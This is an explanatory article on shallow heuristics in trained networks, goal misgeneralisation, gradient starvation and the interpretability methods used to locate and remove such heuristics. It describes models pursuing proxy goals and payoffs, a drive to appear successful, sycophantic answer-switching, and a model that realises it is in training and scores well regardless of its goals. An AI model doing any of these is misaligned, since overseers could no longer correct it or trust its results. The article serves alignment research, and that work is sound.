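# Removing shallow heuristics from trained models to reduce inner misalignment

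## What shallow heuristics are and how they might misalign a model

In machine learning, a shallow heuristic is a simple rule inside a trained model that responds to a surface cue and works in training but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a network may identify birds partly by the background of the photograph, or rely on the mark a scanner leaves on a medical image (*To Use or not to Use Muon*, 2026). Such rules cause errors. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, suspect that rules learned early may also turn into goals that nobody chose as a model grows more capable. If so, finding and removing the rules should bring the model's goals closer to the intended ones. The experimental evidence that training produces shallow rules, and that these rules hold back better ones, is much stronger than the evidence that shallow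 rules turn into goals.

### Networks, training and the rules inside

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label or a move in a game. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. To produce an output, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, which are its internal activity. The activity changes with each input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. A feature is a direction in this activity that represents something recognisable in the input, such as the colour red.

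Engineers train a neural network by choosing a training objective, which scores the network's outputs, and using gradient descent to adjust the weights to improve that score. When the score is a loss, meaning a measure of error, each step calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on a batch of examples, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest. The weights θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η a small step size. In reinforcement learning, the network is an agent that acts in an environment, and the updates make actions that led to reward more likely. In both cases the calculations are local, so they do not favor a change that would improve the score only after many other changes.

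The objective also cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on all the training examples. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could bring the error to zero by learning to play chess or by learning to read the arrows, and without further guidance it typically learns to read the arrows. The arrow is a spurious cue, a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in training but not in general. The heuristic is the network's learned rule of following the arrow.

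*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment that showed the preference in real networks. The experimenters paired a handwritten 0 with a car for one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck for the other, so that either image was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle had no effect. Neither larger networks nor several standard methods for making networks robust changed the result. The 2026 work found networks that do use the vehicle, but ordinary training did not produce them.

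Swapping part of the input shows what a network responds to. To learn which internal part produces the response, researchers use ablation. They switch a component off by setting its activity to zero or to its average, then see how the output changes.

Arguments about heuristics and goals usually also rely on a distinction between a network's world model and the parts that decide what to do. The world model represents how things are and what follows from what. For example, "there is a wall at the end of this corridor" belongs to the world model, while "keep moving right" is a rule that acts on it. This distinction is a way of describing networks, and real ones may not divide so cleanly.

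### Learned goals and the CoinRun agent

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for unintended goals. It considers the possibility that training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That internal objective need not match the training objective, because training selects networks only by their outputs. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the two objectives to match, while outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the designers want. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the goal a model has learned to pursue and the objective it was trained on.

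Their toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second goal would navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of a door.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this kind of failure in small game-playing networks. It is an early result and remains the standard illustration. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for touching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Everything else varied, so the agent had to learn to get past enemies and obstacles in general. When the researchers then placed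 the coin at random, the agent crossed the levels as competently as before but mostly ran past the coin to the end.

What the agent had learned could be described as "run right" or as "go to the wall". To test the second description, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

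This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. It differs from ordinary breakdown, in which an agent in an unfamiliar environment gets stuck or acts at random. The reward was also correct throughout, so a badly written objective was not the cause. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked what 6 was.

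Their definition requires only that behaviour be consistent with some goal, not that the model represent one. Langosco and colleagues also state that their work does not demonstrate a learned optimiser. The CoinRun result therefore shows goal misgeneralisation but does not settle whether the agent is inner misaligned in the 2019 sense. A reflex to press the right-hand key, combined with good reflexes for jumping, could produce much the same behaviour as a search for ways to move right.

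The failure became much rarer when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, but the share needed varies by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar maze games and found that standard training kept misgeneralising until about 10% of levels separated the proxy from the goal in two of them, and about 1% in the third. They also proved why a small share can fail. Suppose total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, a fraction α of the levels separates proxy from goal, and training accepts any agent within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, an agent can earn no reward on those levels and still be accepted. The theorem shows only that a proxy-following agent can survive training in these conditions; which agent training finds depends on what is easier to learn.

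### Why early rules attach to proxies

In *Greed Is the Root of This Evil*, an essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis (2022) discusses how such proxies are linked to the goals of a much more capable system. Ruthenis starts from the order in which a network can learn things. A world model has to grow from the bottom up because complex concepts build on simpler ones, and rules for acting can attach only to concepts the network already has. Early in training, the network can learn a rule like "if bright light, close eyes", but it can't learn a rule about cats until it represents cats. The training objective usually depends on something quite abstract, which the network will not represent for a long time.

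On Ruthenis's account, gradient descent can't build the world model first and attach rules to the right concept later, because each update has to improve the score immediately. Instead, it attaches rules to whatever early concepts correlate with the objective, and by the time the right concept appears, the network is full of substitutes that work well enough. Hubinger and colleagues made a related argument in 2019, that a goal that tracks the training objective directly needs more supporting machinery than one that tracks a proxy, and that a step-by-step process tends to build the parts with fewer dependencies first. They expected systems to become good at pursuing proxies and then "possibly" to become better aligned. Ruthenis is more pessimistic about the second stage.

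The picture fits an agent that learns from reward alone better than it fits a language model. A language model is first trained to predict text, and a better world model directly lowers the loss at that stage. Even so, models learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, collects the evidence. Image classifiers learn differences in class averages before correlations, and subtler statistics later still. Language models form a small subnetwork early in training that predicts each word from the one before it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network initially learns a spurious cue faster than the proper one if the spurious cue is strong enough and agrees with the label often enough.

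This outcome is not inevitable. How greedy training is depends partly on the update rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* compared plain gradient descent with Muon, a newer rule that learns features more evenly, on images of digits with a misleading pixel added. Plain gradient descent prefers the dominant feature, so it did better when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright. The amount of data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between a rule's complexity and its accuracy. They predict that networks will drop simple shortcuts for complex features once there is enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the added complexity. Networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark behaved as predicted.

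### Gradient starvation

Whether a better rule replaces a shallow one depends on how much training pressure remains once the shallow rule is in place. In gradient starvation, the training signal for a better rule weakens once an existing rule gives good results. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* later developed a fuller theory of the effect.

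The usual loss for sorting examples into two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's margin on an example, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the network becomes more confident in that answer. The gradient from the example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) and about 0.007 when m = 5. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently by its colour therefore contributes almost nothing to learning its shape, however informative the shape may be.

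*Gradient Starvation* assigns each feature a strength s, which reflects its prominence in the data, and a response z, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, meaning that the network uses feature 2 less when feature 1 is stronger. The proof that this happens assumes two classes, two features whose learning is coupled, and a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. Experiments on ordinary networks show the same effect. In one, a slight shift of the data points allowed a straight line to separate two classes that had needed a curved boundary. The network then used one coordinate and neglected the other, even with longer training, a different optimiser or the common regularisation methods.

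The work's best-known experiment colours handwritten digits so that colour agrees with the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident based on one feature, raised the score to 68.4%, close to the 73% of a network given no colour information. The experimenters tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions, so the score overstates how well it would work without that access. On photographs of faces, where hair colour correlated with gender, the same approach raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%.

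The improved network learned the better rule but kept the colour heuristic, which matters for any plan to remove heuristics. When the experimenters erased the digits and left only the colours, it followed colour exactly as the ordinary network did. The paper argues that "learning the red arrows is not an issue per se"; the harm lies in never learning chess. Starvation can even help, since a network that stops at the dominant features has less chance to pick up accidental ones. If the only goal is correct answers, getting the network to learn the starved rule as well may be enough. Ruthenis, however, worries about what a leftover heuristic might later become.

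*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the closest experimental test for agents. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to seek an object of a given colour and shape, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then gave each agent pairs of objects to see which it reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and their preference for the second object's new feature was weaker. As starvation would predict, an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

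The effect of order was modest. A model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as one that included it (an error of 0.153 against 0.151), while a model that used only the last stage did clearly worse (0.204). Brown and Young used a single architecture and trained each agent once. They also chose the early goals themselves, so the study provides evidence on whether early goals last, but little on whether training would begin with bad ones without such intervention.

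### From rules to goals

The rest of the argument concerns systems with general-purpose search, an internal procedure that finds plans for whatever goal it is given. One reason to expect training to produce such a procedure is that it has a large advantage over fixed rules in a varied environment. Search can work out each new case as it comes, while a fixed rule has to be right in advance for every case.

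Some trained networks have learned narrow forms of search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They could read the agent's planned route for each box from its internal activity. The agent extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, and abandoned routes that would not work. The researchers could also change what the agent did by altering its internal plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a similar network and found weights that encode how each move changes a position. The network uses this piece of a world model to plan.

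Ruthenis needs two stronger claims, and both are conjectures. The first is that general-purpose search appears late, after the network has a rich world model and many rules. Ruthenis argues that search is abstract and is useless without a good world model, but offers no measurements. The second is that a system either has general-purpose search or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis says only that this "seems plausible", and adds that it is partly true by definition, since nothing can be more than general. But a definition cannot show that general-purpose search appears suddenly during training. The Sokoban agents search well over box-pushing plans and have shown no sign of searching over anything else, which suggests that intermediate cases exist. If search develops gradually alongside the rules, there may be no point in training when a fully developed planner first appears in a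 network whose heuristics are already complete.

If there is such a moment, the ideal update would point the search at the training objective and discard the old rules. Ruthenis thinks gradient descent would not do this, because starvation applies again. The rules together already approximate the objective well, and they hold most of the network's practical know-how. Ruthenis compares the case to a geneticist whose values someone has rewritten overnight to care only about spreading genes. The geneticist knows what a gene is but would still need years to become good at spreading them. Using the search to carry out the existing rules better would improve the score immediately. In CoinRun, the agent would already run right when the planner appeared, and the planner would find better ways of getting right. The agent would then compare plans by how far right they lead, so a rule about what to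 do would have become a goal.

From that point, on this account, strengthening the search usually improves the score more than correcting its target does. Correction resumes when stronger search makes the proxy and the objective diverge during training. It stops permanently if the model realizes that it is in training and can work out what scores well, because it will then score well whatever its goals are. Ruthenis expects the period in which correction works to be short, but lists its length as an open question.

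No experiment described here has observed older heuristics capturing a planner. The closest evidence is behavioural. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, report that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a displayed payoff, such as a score or balance, at the expense of the real task, even in domains held out of training. The payoff is a proxy that functions like a goal, but the behaviour doesn't show whether a rule, a search or some mixture produces it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models' misbehaviour as a fairly general drive to appear successful combined with "various more specific problematic heuristics", and labels this description speculative.

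Some heuristics may also be worth keeping. Charlie Steiner, replying to Ruthenis's essay, pointed out that designers might want gradient descent to get stuck if they can arrange training so that it sticks on sensible, human-scale rules. A more thorough optimiser might pass over these rules in favour of an accurate model of its human judges that can be used to manipulate them, so on this view the quality of the early rules matters more than their number.

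### Where one could intervene

Someone who finds the argument credible could intervene in several ways. The most direct is to find the component that carries the heuristic and remove it, by ablation or by editing the weights. This works only if the rule has a specific location in the model. If Ruthenis is right, it must also be done early, since deleting the original rule may achieve little once a planner is pursuing the same target. A second way is to retrain on examples where the cue gives the wrong answer, as the randomly placed coins did, so that training no longer rewards the rule and again provides a signal for learning a better one. This relies only on the well-supported part of the argument, but it requires knowing the cue, or at least having examples that expose it. Ruthenis proposed two more drastic methods. One is to retrain the model on a different objective, in the hope that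 rules built for the old one fall out of use. The other is to penalise heuristics throughout training, so that few are in place when search develops.

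## Finding the heuristics a model relies on

Researchers have to find a heuristic before they can remove it by editing or retraining the network. Ordinary test scores are little help because developers usually draw the test set from the same source as the training data. A cue that predicts the right answer in training also predicts it in the test, so a model that relies on the cue can score as well as one that has learned the task. Researchers therefore build tests in which the cue no longer predicts the right answer. These tests can show that a model relies on a cue, but finding the part of the network responsible takes experiments on its internal activity, which can be misleading in their own ways.

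### Tests that reverse the cue

A cue-reversed test is a set of examples on which following the spurious cue gives the wrong answer. The best-known one for language is HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019). It tests natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) guarantees that another (the hypothesis) is true. Models usually learn the task from MNLI, a collection of about 390,000 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers.

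McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that natural language inference models use three rules, each a narrower version of the one before. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". Under the subsequence rule, it entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent rule, it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules, because 2,158 of its examples support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them by learning a separate shallow rule about negation.

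HANS consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. A model that finds the sentences confusing should make mistakes in both halves, while a model that follows the rules should do very well on one and very badly on the other. All four models tested showed the second pattern. They almost always answered correctly where the rules worked, but where the rules failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, against 50% for guessing. BERT, then a leading language model, scored about 84% on MNLI but got none of the HANS pairs right in which the hypothesis swapped subject and object. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% on one half and 77% on the other, so difficulty doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

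A dataset can also serve as its own cue-reversed test if someone has recorded the cue. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) sorted examples into one group for each combination of label and cue. Their Waterbirds dataset has four groups because the label is waterbird or landbird and the cue is a water or land background. In all three datasets they studied, average accuracy was much higher than worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any group.

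| Dataset | Label | Cue | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Average accuracy hides the problem because the groups that contradict the cue are small. On data with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point of accuracy. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because all three models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. They had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones.

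### Counting the answers that follow the cue

A low score on one group doesn't prove that a model relies on a heuristic, since the group may be harder or rarer. Experimenters can test for this reliance more directly by planting a cue and recording which wrong answer the model gives. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small language models to evaluate arithmetic expressions, writing out each step. In training, a planted cue always agreed with the answer. In one version the cue was a value from deep in the working that the model could copy, and in another it was whether the answer fell at an odd or even position in the text. The researchers then removed this correlation and measured the shortcut rate, the share of test examples on which the model gave the answer the cue indicated.

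Across six planted signals, accuracy was at least 99.7% while the link between signal and answer held, and between 0.3% and 14.7% once it was broken. The shortcut rate ranged from 69.7% to 99.3%. A second kind of model, which read only the subproblem it was working on and so could not see the signal, still scored between 86% and 99.7%. The test questions had therefore not become too hard. The shortcut rate also shows how much of the failure the planted signal explains. For one signal, the model got 1% of the answers right and followed the signal on about 80%, so roughly a fifth of its answers had some other cause.

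Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran a crossed version of this test on simulated robots that act on a camera image and a written instruction. They trained each system on two tasks and always filmed each task from its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint alone identified the task. They then paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint and counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl location. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but versions of it trained on the same data and built on other pretrained vision-language models often did, including the version built on the model with the best general benchmark scores. Knowing that a cue is in the training data, or how capable a model is in general, is therefore not enough to tell whether the model will use the cue.

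Today's large language models also use cues in sentence inference, according to Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They deleted words that a reader would need and measured how much of a model's performance survived:

R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (clean score − chance)

When the researchers removed all nouns from the test items, every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI. The same systems kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. To test whether the models had memorised MNLI, which is widely copied, the researchers collected 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its known cues. Without nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. The advantage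 reversed when the researchers removed the function words, such as negations, that carry the cues. Memorisation can't explain this pattern because the items were new. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI, but it was the only such model in the study and answered 400 items per task.

### When nobody knows the cue

All of these tests require someone to suspect the cue first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in text classification. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program runs these patterns over the whole dataset, keeps those that tend to occur with a particular label, and repeats the test on held-out examples to weed out coincidences.

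A correlation in the data doesn't show that the classifier uses the pattern. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a trained classifier might ignore the word. UNMASK first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the rewriting reliably lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier exploits.

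On MNLI, the method rediscovered the overlap and negation cues without being given them in advance. It confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns in BERT and 6 in RoBERTa, a related model that was unaffected by the contradiction cues BERT used. On a sentiment task, it found patterns that correlated with the labels but did not confirm that a model relied on any of them. This negative result is useful because a method that always found a heuristic would not help people decide what to remove.

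Researchers can also test an automatic search by planting cues and checking which ones it finds. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five cues in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them. The search clearly named three of those four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts in models that had learned none. Natural cues may be harder to find than planted ones. Any such search is also limited to patterns that its proposer can describe, so it could miss a cue that fits no short description, such as a faint texture across an image.

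### From behaviour to location

To edit a heuristic out of a network, researchers need to know where it is. They often start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) used probes to trace the HANS heuristics through a 24-layer version of BERT. Before the model was trained on MNLI, a probe for the right answer scored close to chance on both MNLI (59%) and HANS (61%). After the model was trained on 16,000 MNLI examples, the probe scored 86% on MNLI and 72% on HANS. The gap was widest in the last five layers, which suggests that the heuristics arise during this training and sit near the output.

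Probes show what a researcher could read from a network's activity, but the network may never use that information. In the robot study, Gerigk and colleagues also blocked connections, stopping the part that produces actions from reading the image at a given layer. They found that visual information pushed the activity towards the cue in the early layers of every system they examined this way. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to counteract this. A network can thus contain both a shortcut and a mechanism that overrides it, and when the override succeeds, testing the network's behaviour alone would not reveal the shortcut.

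### Indirect effects

The general form of such an intervention compares two runs of the network. Take an input x_clean and a second input x_patch that differs in the property of interest, such as the same bird on a different background. Let m be a number computed from the output, for example the score for "waterbird" minus the score for "landbird", and let a be the activity of one component. The indirect effect is the change in m when a researcher overwrites that component with its value from the second run and holds the input fixed:

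IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

Here do(a = a_patch) means setting a to a_patch and running the rest of the computation as usual. When there is no natural second input, setting a to zero gives the effect of ablating it.

The exact calculation needs a fresh run for every component, which is too slow for a network with millions of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe two approximations. Attribution patching assumes that m changes in a straight line as a changes, so the slope at the clean value is enough:

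IE ≈ (∇ₐm at a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward runs and one backward run, the calculation that training already uses for gradients, give this estimate for every component at once. The straight-line assumption fails when the slope changes on the way from one value to the other. The integrated-gradients version therefore averages the slope at N points along the path:

IE ≈ [(1/N) Σ ∇ₐm at αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch] · (a_patch − a_clean), for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

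Suppose one unit in a bird classifier responds to water in the background. The unit's activation is a and the waterbird score is m = 1 + min(a, 2), so the unit raises the score only until a reaches 2. In a photograph with a lake, a = 6 and m = 3. In a photograph of the same bird over land, a = 0 and m = 1.

- The exact effect of patching in the land value is 1 − 3 = −2.
- Attribution patching uses the slope at a = 6. The score is flat there, so the slope is 0 and the estimate is 0 × (0 − 6) = 0. The method misses the unit entirely.
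- Integrated gradients with N = 10 takes the slope at a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, and so on up to 5.4. The slope is 1 at the four points below 2 and 0 at the other six. The average is 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 × (0 − 6) = −2.4, close to the true value. More points would bring it closer.

If the lake photograph had instead given a = 1, below the limit, all three methods would have returned −1. In the small language model that Marks and colleagues studied, attribution patching was accurate for most components but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients. This method takes more compute because the number of runs grows with N and with the depth of the network.

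*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used interventions of this kind to study chat models that answer a question correctly and then switch to a wrong option after the user adds a cue such as "I think the answer is B." It traced the switching to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. In three of the five models, intervening on eight heads undid most of the switches across four kinds of cue. Most of the models already followed cues in plain text before they were trained as assistants. Training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make a model follow cues in the chat format too.

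### Splitting activity into features

Attention heads and single units are awkward things to interpret because each usually takes part in many unrelated computations. If a head helps a model defer to the user's guess and also helps it copy names, a large indirect effect doesn't say which job matters. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a vector of activity x as

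x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present for this input. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce. Training the autoencoder penalises both the size of the error and the sum of the feature strengths, so only a few features are active at a time. Marks and colleagues gave theirs 64 times as many features as x has dimensions. After training, someone reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels the feature.

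The decomposition changes nothing in the network itself, since the terms add back up to x exactly. Researchers can therefore treat each feature, and the error term, as a component and calculate its indirect effect. Keeping the components with the largest effects gives a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to account for a behaviour. To check a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and measured

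faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component averaged. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole behaviour. They also ran the opposite check, in which they removed the circuit and looked at what the rest could still do. For the choice between singular and plural verbs in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance. About 1,500 individual units were needed to explain half of it.

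This approach does not need a list of suspected cues. A person can look through the features with large effects and pick out any that are unrelated to the task, which is how a method called SHIFT chooses what to remove. However, part of a heuristic may lie in the error term, where it still affects the output but nobody can read it. The error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activity, and removing it from the network's main pathway badly damaged performance. Some researchers instead use parameter decomposition, which breaks down the network's weights rather than its activity.

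### Learned pruning masks

Researchers usually measure indirect effects one component at a time, which can miss components that duplicate each other. Suppose two heads detect the same cue and the output depends on the larger of their signals, m = max(a₁, a₂), with a₁ = a₂ = 2. Zeroing either head alone leaves m at 2, so each has an indirect effect of 0, although together they carry the whole heuristic.

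A learned pruning mask searches over combinations. The researcher freezes the network's weights and gives each component i a number zᵢ between 0 and 1. The component's activity then becomes

zᵢaᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)āᵢ

where āᵢ is its average activity, so that zᵢ = 1 leaves it alone and zᵢ = 0 switches it off. Gradient descent adjusts only the z values. It lowers the difference between the outputs of the masked and the full network on a chosen set of examples, plus a penalty λΣzᵢ for keeping components. At the end the researcher rounds each z to 0 or 1. The components left are a subnetwork that suffices for the behaviour on those examples. To look for a heuristic, one can train the mask on ordinary examples and then run the subnetwork on a cue-reversed test. The Heuristic Core study applied masks in this way to BERT.

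In the two-head example, the mask would keep only one head, because keeping both would double the penalty for no gain. That head is sufficient for the heuristic, but someone who deleted it from the full network would find the heuristic still working through the other head. It is therefore also necessary to remove the selected components from the full network and check whether the behaviour disappears. Because the search can choose among very many combinations, it might also find a subnetwork that produces the right outputs through a mechanism the full network doesn't use. Testing the subnetwork on new examples makes that less likely.

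### A goal inside a maze-solving agent

The examples so far concern labels and answers, but the alignment argument is about goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

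In about 5,000 mazes where the cheese and the corner required different turns, the researchers could predict the agent's choice 82.4% of the time from three distances between the turning point, the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. They concluded that the agent had more than one goal and that the layout of the maze determined which one it pursued.

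About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. By inspecting them, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the turning point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influenced behaviour mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

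The researchers then tried to redirect the agent by hand. They changed just one of the 32,768 values at that layer, setting it to a large positive number at a chosen location in one channel. The agent often went to that location and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this measure averaged 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. The agent was harder to redirect to targets far from the route to the top-right corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignored cheese.

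Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the 11 channels can't be the only place where the network represents the cheese. The channels also duplicate one another. This is discouraging for removal, because a goal stored in several places may survive the deletion of any one copy. The study also located only the goal that the designers wanted. Nobody identified the components behind the unintended goal of going to the corner, which persisted during the edits and limited their effect.

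Still, the result goes further than the CoinRun experiment, where observers could only infer a goal from behaviour. Here a readable representation of a destination guided the agent, and changing it changed where the agent went. But as in CoinRun, reflexes could produce the same behaviour, so the result does not show that the agent searches over plans.

### Features that pass the test but are not the model's own

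Changing the activity and watching the output is the strongest kind of evidence described so far, but it can produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied methods that learn which direction in the activity to swap between two inputs so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They showed that such a method can succeed even when the network doesn't work as the hypothesis says. The method needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and the learned swap connects the two even though the network does not. They call the result a parasite feature.

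Their main example is a deliberately absurd rule that a sentence with a female subject takes a plural verb. Suppose a network represents gender and grammatical number as two separate coordinates, with −1 for male and singular and +1 for female and plural. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (+1, −1). Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal between the two axes with that of "the woman" moves "the man" by √2, to (0, 0). Its number coordinate is now halfway to plural, although both phrases are singular. A map that also stretches the movement can make it fully plural. The researchers proved that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough and there is a suitable output direction. They then trained one on a real language model, Pythia-1B, and it made plural verbs more likely, as the absurd rule requires.

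A more plausible hypothesis can fail in the same way. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column, and a benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that language models compute the same carry. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues learned a way to swap activity between sums that controlled the carry. Swapping in activity from a sum with no carry, such as 18 + 11, could make the model answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. But ordinary addition hardly depended on the two dimensions that the swap used. When they ablated those dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before.

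This suggests two checks for a supposed heuristic. The first is ablation. If the model relies on a component to follow a cue, removing that component should reduce cue-following on ordinary inputs more than removing random directions of the same size does. A small effect isn't conclusive, because other components can compensate. The second check is to map which outputs each region of the activity produces and see where natural inputs fall. For the link between a plural subject and a plural verb, which is a real feature, natural inputs already lay in the region that produces their outputs. For the carry, inputs with and without a carry differed along one line, while the output changed along a perpendicular one.

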